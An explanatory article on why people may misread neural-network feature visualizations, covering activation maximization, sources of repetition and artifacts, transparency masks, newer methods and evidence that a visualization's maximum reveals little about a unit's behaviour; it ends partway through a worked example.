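# Confirmation Bias and Readability Problems in Human Interpretation of Feature Visualizations

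## What feature visualizations are and why readers may misread them

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that makes one part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, generate these images to learn what that part responds to, such as a stripe at a certain angle, fur, or the front of a car. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009, and it became popular after *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed that fairly simple methods could produce clear, detailed pictures.

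A feature visualization comes without a caption, so a person has to describe what it shows. The images are strange, and the same motif may repeat across the image among shapes that make little difference to the network. Researchers have warned that this makes the images hard to read, and that readers may see in them whatever they expected to see.

### Units, activations and activation maximization

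Most of this research concerns convolutional neural networks, which process a picture in layers. In each layer, small filters slide across the picture or the previous layer's output, and each filter produces one number at every position. Each filter's numbers form a grid called a channel (some papers say "feature map"). A unit is whichever part of the network a researcher wants to interpret, usually one channel. In the last layer of a network that sorts pictures into categories, a unit may stand for a category such as "white shark".

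A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given picture. A channel outputs a whole grid of numbers, so researchers usually average them over all positions. If the channel's filter responds to fur, this average is high for a close-up of a sheepdog and low for a photograph of a clear sky. Saying that a unit "detects" fur is shorthand for this pattern of high and low numbers.

Activation maximization, the procedure that produces a feature visualization, starts from an image of random noise. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. For each number, a computer can calculate whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the unit's activation, and by how much. Together, these results form the gradient. The program changes every number slightly in the direction that raises the activation, computes the gradient for the new image, and repeats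 this many times, leaving the network unchanged.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem in one line, which in simplified notation reads:

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λ · R(x) ]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the image that maximizes the expression in brackets. That image, x*, is the feature visualization. In practice, following the gradient leads to a nearby peak that may not be the highest, so different starting images can give different results.

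The penalty is needed because without it, the optimization produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still gets a very strong response. Olah and colleagues compare this image to an optical illusion for networks. If the optimization runs long enough, traces of what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs tend to appear, but the noise dominates. The noisy patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small alterations that make a network give a wrong answer.

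Researchers have tried many ways to keep noise out of the images. One is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, which suppresses fine patterns but, as Fel and colleagues point out, also suppresses edges that the unit may respond to. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by up to 5 degrees. A more drastic method restricts the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. The results look like photographs, but it is unclear which parts come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

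Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, replaces the penalty with a fixed constraint. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). MACO holds the strengths at their average over a large set of photographs and lets the optimization change only the positions. This keeps out excess fine detail but lowers the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed both the random cropping and the noise that they also use to stabilize the image, the activation in one network rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images looked less natural. A feature visualization is therefore always a compromise between activating the unit and making sense to a person, and viewers cannot tell from the image how the two were balanced.

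### Natural exemplars

A simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to look through existing pictures. A natural exemplar is an image from a dataset that activates a unit strongly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe a typical selection in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They passed the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, through a network and averaged the unit's output over all positions for each photograph. They then sorted the photographs by that average and drew their exemplars from the extreme end of the list.

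Olah and colleagues argue for synthesizing images because photographs contain things that merely accompany the cause of a unit's response. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and most of the grass in the dataset has cows standing on it. The top exemplars will then show cows, and a reader may well conclude that the unit detects cows. According to their argument, an optimized image should contain the grass but not the cows.

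Photographs also have advantages over optimized images. Because they vary, they can reveal that a unit responds to several different things, and they can show weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest. Optimization generally produces one extreme positive example. Olah and colleagues show a unit that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies, which no single picture of a face would reveal.

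Borowski and colleagues found that their feature visualizations almost always produced activations about ten times as large as natural exemplars did. When they stopped the optimization early, at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. So the recognizable content that readers rely on to interpret a feature visualization appears at activations well beyond those of real photographs.

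### The warning and its source

Fel and colleagues briefly warn that repeated patterns and unimportant elements are common in feature visualizations and can lead to "readability problems or confirmation biases". The warning appears where they introduce a transparency mask, a map that fades out the parts of an image that contribute little to the activation. Readability is how easily a person can tell what an image shows and which of its parts matter to the unit.

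They cite only the paper by Borowski and colleagues in support. That paper compares how well people predict a unit's response after seeing feature visualizations or natural exemplars, so it is relevant to readability, but it does not discuss confirmation bias. Repeated patterns come up only in the interviews after the experiment, where participants listed them among the cues they had used to choose an answer, which suggests that repetition sometimes helped. The warning about bias is therefore a plausible conjecture that the cited work did not test.

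In the same paper, Fel and colleagues present a website that shows each feature visualization beside crops from photographs, and they expect the two views together to reduce confirmation bias. They tested neither their warning about the bias nor this remedy. Their experiment with human participants measured how often people correctly predicted the network's preference, and did not vary what they believed beforehand.

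### Confirmation bias in psychology

Confirmation bias is a term from psychology. Nickerson (1998), in the research review *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in a one-sided way that favors what a person already believes, expects or is trying out as a hypothesis. Unlike a lawyer who knowingly argues one side of a case, people with this bias usually believe they are weighing the evidence fairly. A researcher who has published a claim about a unit has a motive to defend it, but Nickerson reports that people also favor hypotheses whose truth makes no difference to them.

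*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes a much-cited experiment of this second kind, the 2-4-6 task. Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples, telling them after each one whether it fitted. A participant who guessed "successive even numbers" would typically try a few triples like 8-10-12, hear that each fitted, and announce this as the rule. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Wason reported that only 6 of the 29 participants found it without first announcing a wrong one; 13 reached one wrong conclusion and 9 reached two or more.

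Researchers disagree about whether this shows a bias toward one's own beliefs. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists had labeled confirmation bias is better understood as a positive test strategy, in which people test a hypothesis on cases where they expect it to hold. People can use this strategy without being attached to the hypothesis, and it can expose an error quickly. If the real rule had been "even numbers below ten", the triple 8-10-12 would have shown at once that "successive even numbers" was wrong. The strategy fails in Wason's task because every triple that fits the guess also fits the real rule.

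Nickerson recounts an earlier objection, made by the psychologist Wetherick in 1962, that we cannot tell from the triple a participant proposes why he proposed it. Someone who tries 3-5-7 may be looking for support for "numbers increasing by two", or may be trying to rule out "even numbers". Similarly, we cannot tell from a wrong description of a feature visualization how the reader arrived at it.

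### The dog detector that responds to fur

One of the units that Olah and colleagues present has the same structure as the 2-4-6 task. Its feature visualization shows a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges, and anyone who saw only this image might infer that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, adding a term to the formula that favors differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, but they all had the texture of fur. Natural exemplars, which included a spoon whose color and texture resembled a dog's coat, broadly confirmed that the unit detects fur texture.

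A reader might suspect, before seeing any images, that a unit detects dogs. The first image looks furry and dog-like, which seems to confirm his guess. He then tries photographs of dogs, and they all activate the unit. But the unit responds to fur, and dogs' heads are furry, so his guess is again too narrow and no number of dog photographs will correct it. He would have to test the spoon to discover the mistake.

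The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(image | dog detector) / P(image | fur detector)

When the ratio is near 1, the image barely helps the reader choose between the two explanations. In an invented example, a reader starts out 70 percent confident that the unit detects dogs and 30 percent confident that it detects fur. A dog detector would produce a furry, dog-like image with probability 0.9, and a fur detector would do so with probability 0.8, since most of the fur in the network's training pictures belongs to animals. The ratio is 1.125, so the reader's confidence in the dog detector should rise to about 72 percent. The spoon then activates the unit strongly, which has a probability of 0.02 if the unit detects dogs and 0.4 if it detects fur.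 This ratio is 0.05, so confidence in the dog detector should fall to about 12 percent.

Nickerson reviews evidence that people often consider how probable an observation is if their hypothesis is true but neglect how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false, which psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity. If a dog detector has a 90 percent chance of producing an image, a reader who thinks "this is just what a dog detector would produce" is right. But the reader has learned almost nothing about whether the unit detects dogs without also considering how probable the image would be if it didn't.

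Still, misreading this example does not prove that a reader is biased. Someone with no prior suspicion could conclude from the eyes and curved edges that the picture shows a dog's head, because it looks like one.

### Four errors with different causes

The phrase "readability problems or confirmation biases" covers at least four errors, which writers on the subject often conflate. The simplest is that the reader recognizes nothing. Borowski and colleagues found units whose images seemed to share no feature that people have a concept for. A reader who admits to recognizing nothing draws no false conclusion, but in a forced-choice experiment they have to guess, and the guess is recorded.

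A reader may also recognize the content correctly but attend to the wrong part of it. The image of the fur unit does contain eyes, but "eyes" is a bad description of what the unit responds to. Conversely, Borowski and colleagues mention units whose response seemed to depend on something as small as an eye, which a reader who described the whole animal would miss. Transparency masks address this error but do little to prevent the others.

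Seeing a pattern that is not there is a different problem. Nickerson describes experiments from the late 1960s in which Chapman and Chapman showed people drawings of human figures, each paired with statements about the personality of the person who drew it. The drawings and traits had no relation, but participants reported the relations they had expected. Expectation could similarly lead someone looking at a feature visualization to see a snout in a swirl of texture. But people also see faces in clouds without expecting to, so an imagined snout is evidence of confirmation bias only if the viewer saw it because they expected a dog.

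Readers can defend a prior belief only if they form it before they see contrary evidence. In a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter, also described in Nickerson's review, people watched a blurred picture come slowly into focus and said at each stage what they thought it was. Those who had made a guess from the blur stuck to it even when the picture was clear enough for people who hadn't seen the blurrier versions to identify. Similarly, a reader who has decided that a feature is a "dog detector" might see the spoon among the top exemplars and attribute it to a quirk of the dataset.

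Any of the four errors could produce low accuracy in an experiment, so low accuracy cannot establish confirmation bias. A 1983 study by Darley and Gross is a better model. They showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a test. The group that believed she came from a wealthy background rated her performance above her grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below. To show confirmation bias in reading feature visualizations, a researcher would have to give two groups the same image and different expectations, and find that they read it differently.

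Even then, a skeptic could reply that people who start with different beliefs should still disagree after seeing the same weak evidence. In the dog detector example, a reader who began at 70 percent should finish well above one who began at 30. A stricter test would be to show readers an image that is equally probable under both hypotheses and check whether their confidence rises anyway. Nickerson cites experiments in which people drew colored beads from a bag and had to judge its mix of colors. A bead sometimes strengthened their favored hypothesis even when its color was equally probable under the alternative.

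## Why the images contain repeated patterns and unimportant elements

Repeated patterns and unimportant elements, which Fel and colleagues mention together, have mostly different causes. Repetition comes largely from the quantity that activation maximization raises, which is usually an average over a whole channel. Unimportant elements come from the starting noise, the network's architecture, the additions researchers make to keep the image readable, and sometimes a second network that generates the image.

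### Averaging over a channel favors copies

Suppose a channel's grid has 14 by 14 positions, and one eye in the image produces a response of 10 at one position and 0 at the other 195. The average response is 10/196, or about 0.05. If the image has an eye at every second position in both directions, it contains 49 eyes, and the average is 490/196, or 2.5. A single eye would need to produce a response of 490 to reach the same average.

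Raising the response by 1 at any position raises the average by 1/196, so the gradient pushes the rest of the image toward eyes even while one eye is forming in a corner. The copies interfere with each other only when they overlap. In an image 224 pixels wide, neighboring positions on this grid are 16 pixels apart, so each of the 49 eyes has its own square of 32 by 32 pixels. A larger pattern would appear fewer times. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) also reports that optimizing for an entire channel fills the whole image with copies of whatever the channel responds to strongly.

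Rows of eyes in an image are weak evidence that the unit detects groups of eyes or a spotted texture, though a reader may conclude that it does. Some units do respond to repeating textures, and their images fill with repetition, but an ordinary eye detector would produce much the same picture, so the repetition is about equally likely in either case. A better test is to give the network a picture with one eye in it. An eye detector should respond at that position about as strongly as it does to each eye in the full pattern, while a unit that needs the repetition should respond much less.

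The same arithmetic applies to many units that represent categories. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, averages its last grids over all positions before it scores the categories. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) shows highly repetitive category images for this network, made with MACO and with an older method. The paper also found similar repetition in images for a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and usually scores the categories from a single summary vector. Averaging is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

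MACO's random cropping may also encourage repeated patterns. At each step, the program cuts out a piece of the image, on average a quarter of it, enlarges it and computes the activation for it alone. An image therefore does well if every piece contains a copy of the pattern. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping, they measured how realistic the images were and how strongly they activated the unit, but not how often patterns repeated. The enlargement can also mislead readers about a pattern's size, because the network responded to a magnified version of what the finished image shows.

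### What a single neuron leaves open

A researcher can maximize the channel's response at one position, which papers often call a single neuron, instead of its average response across all positions. Copies of the pattern elsewhere in the image then don't increase the response. The neuron's output depends only on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. The gradient is exactly zero for pixels outside that region, so if the program adjusts each pixel independently, those pixels keep their initial noise.

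Areas of the image that cannot affect the neuron often change anyway, and may acquire colors and soft shapes. Olah and colleagues describe the image as a sum of waves instead of adjusting pixels directly, and they scale the waves so that broad ones change more easily than fine ones. A broad wave extends across the whole image, so changing it to improve the middle also alters the corners. The researchers also shift the image randomly, which brings some pixels from just outside the receptive field into it.

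Pixels within the receptive field also differ in how much they influence a neuron, and Mordvintsev and colleagues point out that a viewer cannot tell the areas with a strong influence from those with almost none. They say that this problem does not arise for whole channels, because every pixel is then near the center of some position's receptive field. The two formulas can therefore lead to different misreadings. A viewer of a channel image may think that a unit responds to many eyes when it responds to one, while a viewer of a single-neuron image may think that the unit responds to an eye against a greenish background when the green has no effect.

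### Leftover noise and fine patterns

Even when every pixel can affect the activation, some areas receive only weak gradients. Görgün and colleagues report that the irrelevant areas of their images stay mostly unchanged during optimization and are essentially noise. A reader may mistake this noise for part of the feature and describe the unit as detecting sand or rough stone. Noise is harder to recognize in MACO images, because random noise with the same frequency magnitudes as photographs looks like clouds, and people easily see shapes in clouds.

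Fine, high-frequency patterns do raise the activation. They arise partly because many networks move their filters across the picture in steps of more than one pixel. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, then 2, 3 and 4, then 4, 5 and 6. It covers pixels 2 and 4 twice, but pixels 1, 3 and 5 only once. In two dimensions, it covers some pixels four times, some twice and some once. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbors, in a checkerboard pattern that the optimization can transfer to the image. Pooling, in which a network summarizes each small block of numbers by a single number, has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues think both are an important part of the explanation, but say they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

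The problem is worse in some newer networks. Fel and colleagues used Olah's method on one vision transformer to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and measured how much of each image consisted of fine detail. On average, the images had far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

A reader may wrongly conclude from these patterns that the unit detects woven cloth or mesh. The patterns still matter to the network because they activate the unit strongly, although they are rare in photographs. Whether a description of the unit should include them depends on whether the reader wants to know what activates it in ordinary use or everything that could activate it.

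### Penalties, transformations and ways of encoding the image

The methods that remove fine patterns leave marks of their own. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the image that maximizes a(x) − λ · R(x), the activation minus the penalty, is also the most probable image under the distribution

p(x) ∝ exp(a(x)) · exp(−λ · R(x))

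where ∝ means "proportional to". The unit determines the first factor and the researcher's penalty determines the second. The picture is a product of both, and nothing in it separates the unit's share from the penalty's. If the penalty punishes differences between neighboring pixels, for example, the image will be smoother than anything the unit alone would favor.

Changing λ, the weight on the penalty, can change which image scores higher. Suppose a sharp image has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 4, and a blurry one has an activation of 8 and a penalty of 1. The blurry image scores higher when λ is 1, by 7 to 6, but the sharp image scores higher when λ is 0.5, by 8 to 7.5. A reader who sees only the blurry image may infer that the unit responds more to soft shapes, although the sharp image activates it more.

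Random transformations can mislead the reader in a similar way. Constantly shifting the image during optimization removes thin lines that activate the unit only at an exact position, but leaves thick ones. The reader may then suppose that the unit prefers thick lines or tolerates shifts, when the procedure would have produced a shift-tolerant image for almost any unit.

Even without a penalty, the way the program encodes an image affects the result. Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that optimization usually has many possible end points, and that changing the encoding makes some of them easier to reach. A new encoding may also rule out some images entirely. In one demonstration, they encoded the image as a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, then adjusted that network so that the image activated a unit. The resulting pictures resemble photographs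 of moving colored lights, and small networks with more layers give finer detail. Someone who did not know about the encoding might describe the unit as a detector of glowing curves.

### Terms that force images to differ

To get varied images for the fur detector described earlier, Olah and colleagues use a diversity term, which lowers the score when the images resemble one another. They compare the images by how the filters in a layer respond together. For each image and each pair of filters i and j, they calculate

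G(i, j) = sum over all positions of [response of filter i × response of filter j]

The table of these sums, called a Gram matrix, describes the image's textures. An entry is large if its two filters often respond at the same place. The program treats each table as a list of numbers, computes the cosine similarity between each pair of lists (1 if they are proportional), and subtracts the similarities from the total score. To reduce this penalty, the images have to differ in content or texture, because each entry adds up all positions and moving an eye from left to right hardly changes the table.

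Olah and colleagues warn that the diversity term can also make unrelated things appear, such as eyes. This may follow from the formula, because four images full of fur have nearly identical tables. Adding an eye to one of them activates filters that are barely active in the other three, which lowers the similarity and may reduce the target activation only slightly.

A reader who finds an eye in one image out of four may conclude that the unit responds to both fur and eyes. This is plausible, because some units, called polysemantic, do respond strongly to several unrelated things. To check, the reader could paint over the eye and see whether the activation falls. The diversity term also may not divide a unit's content as a person would. Olah and colleagues would have liked the images for a unit that responds to balls to show soccer balls separately from golf and tennis balls, but the images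 did not differ in that way.

### Image generators that add their own detail

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla et al., 2025) generates images with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures, and leaves that model unchanged. It passes each image to the network under study and adjusts the text prompt to increase the chosen unit's activation.

In this arrangement, the unit influences only the prompt, and Stable Diffusion generates the whole image. If the search finds a prompt like "sheepdog", the generator may well add a lawn, because photographs of sheepdogs often have one. A reader who sees a realistic dog on realistic grass may conclude that the unit responds to both. A learned generator therefore brings back the confusion between grass and cows that optimization was supposed to remove. The lawn is also harder to recognize as an artifact than blurry noise, because nothing about it suggests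 that the generator added it.

Zhou and colleagues showed that two pictures can activate a unit about equally and still suggest different descriptions. They generated four pictures for one unit, adding a second score that measured how well each picture matched a fixed piece of text. The activations stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the text score rose from about 4 to about 41, and the pictures changed into visibly different things. This example covers only one unit and four pictures, so we can't tell from it how often such changes occur.

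Zhou and colleagues also argue that prompts are too limited to capture what many units inside a network respond to. A unit may respond to a texture or a curve that no prompt can describe. The search then returns the closest image that a prompt can produce, so the reader sees a recognizable object instead of the texture or curve.

### Transparency masks

Mordvintsev and colleagues make the transparency mask part of the optimization. Each pixel gets an opacity between 0 and 1 in addition to its color, and at each step the program lays the image over a new random background:

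picture shown to the network = color × opacity + background × (1 − opacity)

The background has to change because, over a fixed black background, a transparent pixel would be a black pixel, and the unit might respond to the black. With a new background each time, a pixel can become transparent without reducing the activation only if the activation hardly depends on what appears there. Mordvintsev and colleagues tried photographs and several kinds of noise as backgrounds, and the choice made no meaningful difference as long as the backgrounds were random enough.

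Left to itself, this procedure would make the whole image opaque, since the program could then control every pixel. So Mordvintsev and colleagues change the score to

score = activation × (1 − average opacity)

Suppose a nearly opaque image has an activation of 12 and an average opacity of 0.9. Its score is 1.2. A smaller patch with an activation of 8 and an average opacity of 0.3 scores 5.6, so the program selects the patch.

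This formula reduces repetition in channel images but does not remove it. In the earlier example, suppose each of the 49 eyes covers 1/49 of the image and the background adds nothing. With k eyes, the activation is proportional to k and the score is proportional to k × (1 − k/49). The score rises from 0.05 with one eye to a maximum of about 0.62 with 24 or 25 eyes, then falls to 0 with all 49. The mask would therefore leave about half of the image covered in opaque eyes.

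Fel and colleagues obtain a mask with less computation. At every step, MACO already calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, because it needs these gradients to adjust its waves. The program stores the gradients and averages them at the end. Areas with large average gradients stay visible and the others fade. The method resembles SmoothGrad, an earlier technique that averages gradients over many noisy copies of a picture to show which pixels affected a network's answer.

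The two kinds of mask show different things. Mordvintsev and colleagues replace the transparent areas with random content throughout the optimization, which favors images that work without those areas. A gradient describes only the effect of a small change. If a unit's response to an eye has leveled off, small changes to the eye will barely affect it, even though removing the eye would. Averaging the gradients over all the steps helps, because the eye had large gradients while it was forming, but it may also highlight an area that mattered early on and no longer does. Görgün and colleagues use a third variant, which accumulates the gradients of a formula that compares the image with photographs. This mask marks the areas that had to change for the image to resemble the photographs, which may not be the areas the unit responds to.

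At best, a mask shows where the important content is, so a reader who mistakes fur for a dog's head will still do so when the background is gone. It also will not hide fine patterns that raise the activation. A mask could reduce confirmation bias in one respect, because a program selects the important areas without using the reader's hypothesis, so the reader is less free to pick out a corner that happens to support it. But fading the odd-looking remainder may remove details that would have made the reader doubt their first guess.

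Fel and colleagues tested their mask as part of a 2023 experiment in which people predicted which of two pictures a unit would respond to more strongly. Compared with people who saw no visualizations, those who saw MACO images with the mask had about 2.0 times the odds of answering correctly, and those who saw them without the mask had about 2.5 times the odds. The difference between the two MACO groups was not statistically significant. With 174 participants spread over four groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but people did slightly worse with the mask. All the units stood for whole categories, such as broccoli or a cowboy boot, so readers may not have needed help finding the important part. A mask might be more useful for units deeper inside a network, which this experiment did not include.

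### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to prevent the unwanted content from forming. VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, matches reference images instead of maximizing the activation. It selects 50 photographs, or crops from photographs, that belong to the category or activate the unit strongly. It then adjusts the synthetic image until the channels in several layers respond to it much as they respond to the references.

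To compare the responses, the program sorts each channel's values by size and measures the squared differences between the two sorted lists. For example, suppose a channel with 196 positions typically responds to a reference photograph with a single 10 and zeros elsewhere. A synthetic image with one matching pattern has a difference of 0. An image with 49 copies has 48 values of 10 where the reference has 0, so the average squared difference is 4,800/196, or about 24.5. The comparison therefore penalizes repetition unless the photographs contain it too. However, sorting discards the positions, and Görgün and colleagues concede that VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. Their examples of failures include a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

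Matching an image to reference photographs can also bring in whatever surrounds the relevant object. If a unit responds to birds' beaks and most of the birds stand on grass, the photographs will activate grass channels as well. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each response by a relevance score. A standard technique computes these scores by tracing the unit's activation back through the network and dividing the credit among earlier responses. With the scores, the image for a category of mushroom showed little more than the cap and its coloring. Without them, it included the stem and was easier for a person to recognize. A more faithful image may therefore be less readable when it leaves out elements that help people recognize the object but matter little to the unit.

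Görgün and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant content the images contain by giving category images back to the ResNet50 they had used to make them. The network assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's images to the intended category, but only 29 percent of MACO's. It classified a MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place, so the image evidently contained material that activated units for other categories. The comparison depends on how Görgün and colleagues ran MACO, the competing method, though. Fel and colleagues used another version of ResNet50 and larger images, and reported that six other networks recognized between 82 and 97 percent of MACO's images.

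VITAL shapes its images to resemble photographs that strongly activate the unit, so the images tend to agree with those photographs. If a reader finds a dog in both, the match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the dog in the VITAL image partly derives from the photographs.

EnergyDPS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like, computes how to change it to raise the unit's activation, and nudges the process in that direction. In theory, the pictures then follow the distribution

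q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the picture according to the diffusion model and β sets how strongly the unit pulls. A picture with 49 eyes would gain activation but lose probability, because such photographs are rare. The method needs no text prompt, so it can also depict things that are hard to put into words.

Zhou and colleagues had four people rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly sets of images for 100 units shared a concept, without knowing which method had made them. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. The units had no known correct descriptions, so the ratings could not be checked for accuracy, and a generator that turned an odd texture into a plausible animal might also score highly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns that influence the network.

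## Mathematical and computational evidence on what a maximum can reveal

A careful, unbiased reader can still misjudge a unit if the feature visualization lacks the information they need. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, investigate this by comparing a network's responses to photographs and to feature visualizations, layer by layer, and by proving how little a function's highest and lowest points reveal about the rest of it. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations mislead while its behavior on photographs hardly changes.

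### Comparing responses layer by layer

If a unit in the last layer responds to cats, photographs of cats should activate earlier units that respond to things like paws and fur. A good feature visualization for "cat" should activate many of the same earlier units. If it activates the cat unit through different ones, a reader who studies its details may learn little about how the network recognizes cats in photographs.

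Geirhos and colleagues turned this reasoning into a sanity check, a simple test that a trustworthy method should pass. They ran it on Inception-V1, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They chose units in the last layer because, unlike units deeper inside the network, each stands for a category known in advance. They picked ten categories at random, generated ten feature visualizations for each with the method of Olah and colleagues, and excluded photographs the network misclassified. Comparing all the validation photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample.

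For each picture, a layer outputs a list of numbers, up to 802,816 in Inception-V1. The program compares two pictures' lists by their Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the numbers rank within each list. The correlation is 1 if both lists have the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

Geirhos and colleagues averaged this correlation over pairs of photographs from the same category, pairs from different categories, and pairs of one photograph and one feature visualization for the same category. They then rescaled the result:

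score = (c_vis − c_diff) / (c_same − c_diff)

Here c_vis is the average correlation between photographs and feature visualizations, c_same is the average for photographs of the same category, and c_diff is the average for photographs of different categories. If c_same is 0.40, c_diff is 0.30 and c_vis is 0.31 in some layer, the score is 0.1, and the "cat" visualization there is hardly more similar to a cat photograph than an airplane photograph is.

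The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. The rise is unsurprising, because the optimization had increased the activation of a last-layer unit that represents the category. Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activations in late layers may still have come about in different ways. They accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But they expect it to resemble photographs in the middle and later layers, which respond to more complex features, and the scores stay low well beyond the earliest layers.

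### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their check supports the narrower claim that Inception-V1 does not process the visualizations the way it processes typical photographs of the same category.

The scores might be low because the network responds differently to anything unfamiliar. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated c_same and c_diff with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same categories, on which standard networks are roughly 10 to 15 percent less accurate. NINCO contains only things that belong to none of ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, same-category photographs in these collections still resembled each other much more than the feature visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. Ordinary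 unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the low scores, although Geirhos and colleagues note that feature visualizations may be much stranger to the network than anything in NINCO.

The control leaves another explanation open. Photographs of sheep tend to include grass, which makes the network's responses to them more alike. Olah and colleagues intend optimized images to leave out the grass, and an image that did so would lose some of that similarity and score lower. Photographs in NINCO of the same thing probably share surroundings too. The correlation also gives equal weight to every number in a layer, including those that barely affect the unit. An image could therefore produce normal activations in the few channels that matter and still score poorly because of the others.

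A high score can also be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a visualization of realistic cows on grass could pass the check even if the unit responded only to the grass, so they treat the check as necessary but not sufficient. The check also involves no readers, so someone might correctly recognize a cat in an image that scores 0, or recognize nothing in one that scores 1.

### Later layer comparisons

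*Feature Accentuation*, a paper from the same year, reuses the check with a different correlation measure. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise and maximizes

activation − λ × distance from the photograph's activations in a chosen layer

Ordinary feature visualizations again scored low. The new images correlated with photographs of the category more strongly than the photographs did with each other, which the paper calls "supernatural".

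A score above 1 may mean that an image is unusually typical of its category. If half of the response to each photograph is shared by the whole category and half is specific to that photograph, two photographs correlate at 0.5, but a picture that produced only the shared half would correlate with each photograph at about 0.71. The check also favors the method, because the method starts from a photograph and the formula penalizes changes to the network's internal response.

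Starting from a photograph can create a new misreading. When the program modified a picture of an iguana to activate the "school bus" unit, features of a school bus appeared in it. The paper warns that an observer might think the network had detected something like a school bus in the original picture, which in fact strongly inhibited that unit.

In 2025, Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison for five dog breeds. They plotted the responses of the network's second-to-last layer on a two-dimensional map that places similar responses near each other. The photographs formed five groups, one for each breed. Images made with the older method of Olah and colleagues all landed on one spot away from the photographs, while VITAL's images landed in the middle of the correct groups, as expected from how VITAL makes them. Images from another method, DeepInversion, also landed in the correct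 groups, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognize a dog in them. A network can evidently respond to an image much as it does to photographs even when people find the image hard to read.

Researchers have also applied layer comparisons to heatmaps that mark which parts of a picture influenced a network. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) measures how far a network's activations move from their normal values when someone perturbs a picture. In the early layers of ResNet50, the distances for competing methods are so similar that the methods are hard to tell apart. Early layers can also make the score used by Geirhos and colleagues unstable. If photographs of the same category are barely more alike than photographs of different ones, the formula divides by a number near zero, and a tiny change in c_vis shifts the score a lot. They left out the few layers where c_same and c_diff differed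 by less than 0.01.

### Two units with the same maximum and minimum

The mathematical argument assumes that the optimization always succeeds. The reader receives the image with the highest possible activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations, which is better evidence than any real program could provide. The reader then has to predict the unit's activation for a new picture.

The activations of two invented units, A and B, depend only on how much of the picture shows fur. Between the amounts in the table, the activations change linearly.

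| Share of the picture that shows fur | Activation of unit A | Activation of unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A hardly responds until fur fills half the picture, while unit B has almost reached its maximum by then. Yet both have the same feature visualization, a picture full of fur with an activation of 1, and the same lowest-scoring image, a picture without fur.

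Now the reader sees a photograph that is half fur. The evidence is identical for A and B, so the reader has to make the same prediction for both. Any prediction will be wrong by at least 0.48 for at least one of the units. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.48 for both, and a prediction of 0.9 is close for B but wrong by 0.88 for A. The reader cannot even tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum, because it is near the minimum for A and near the maximum for B.

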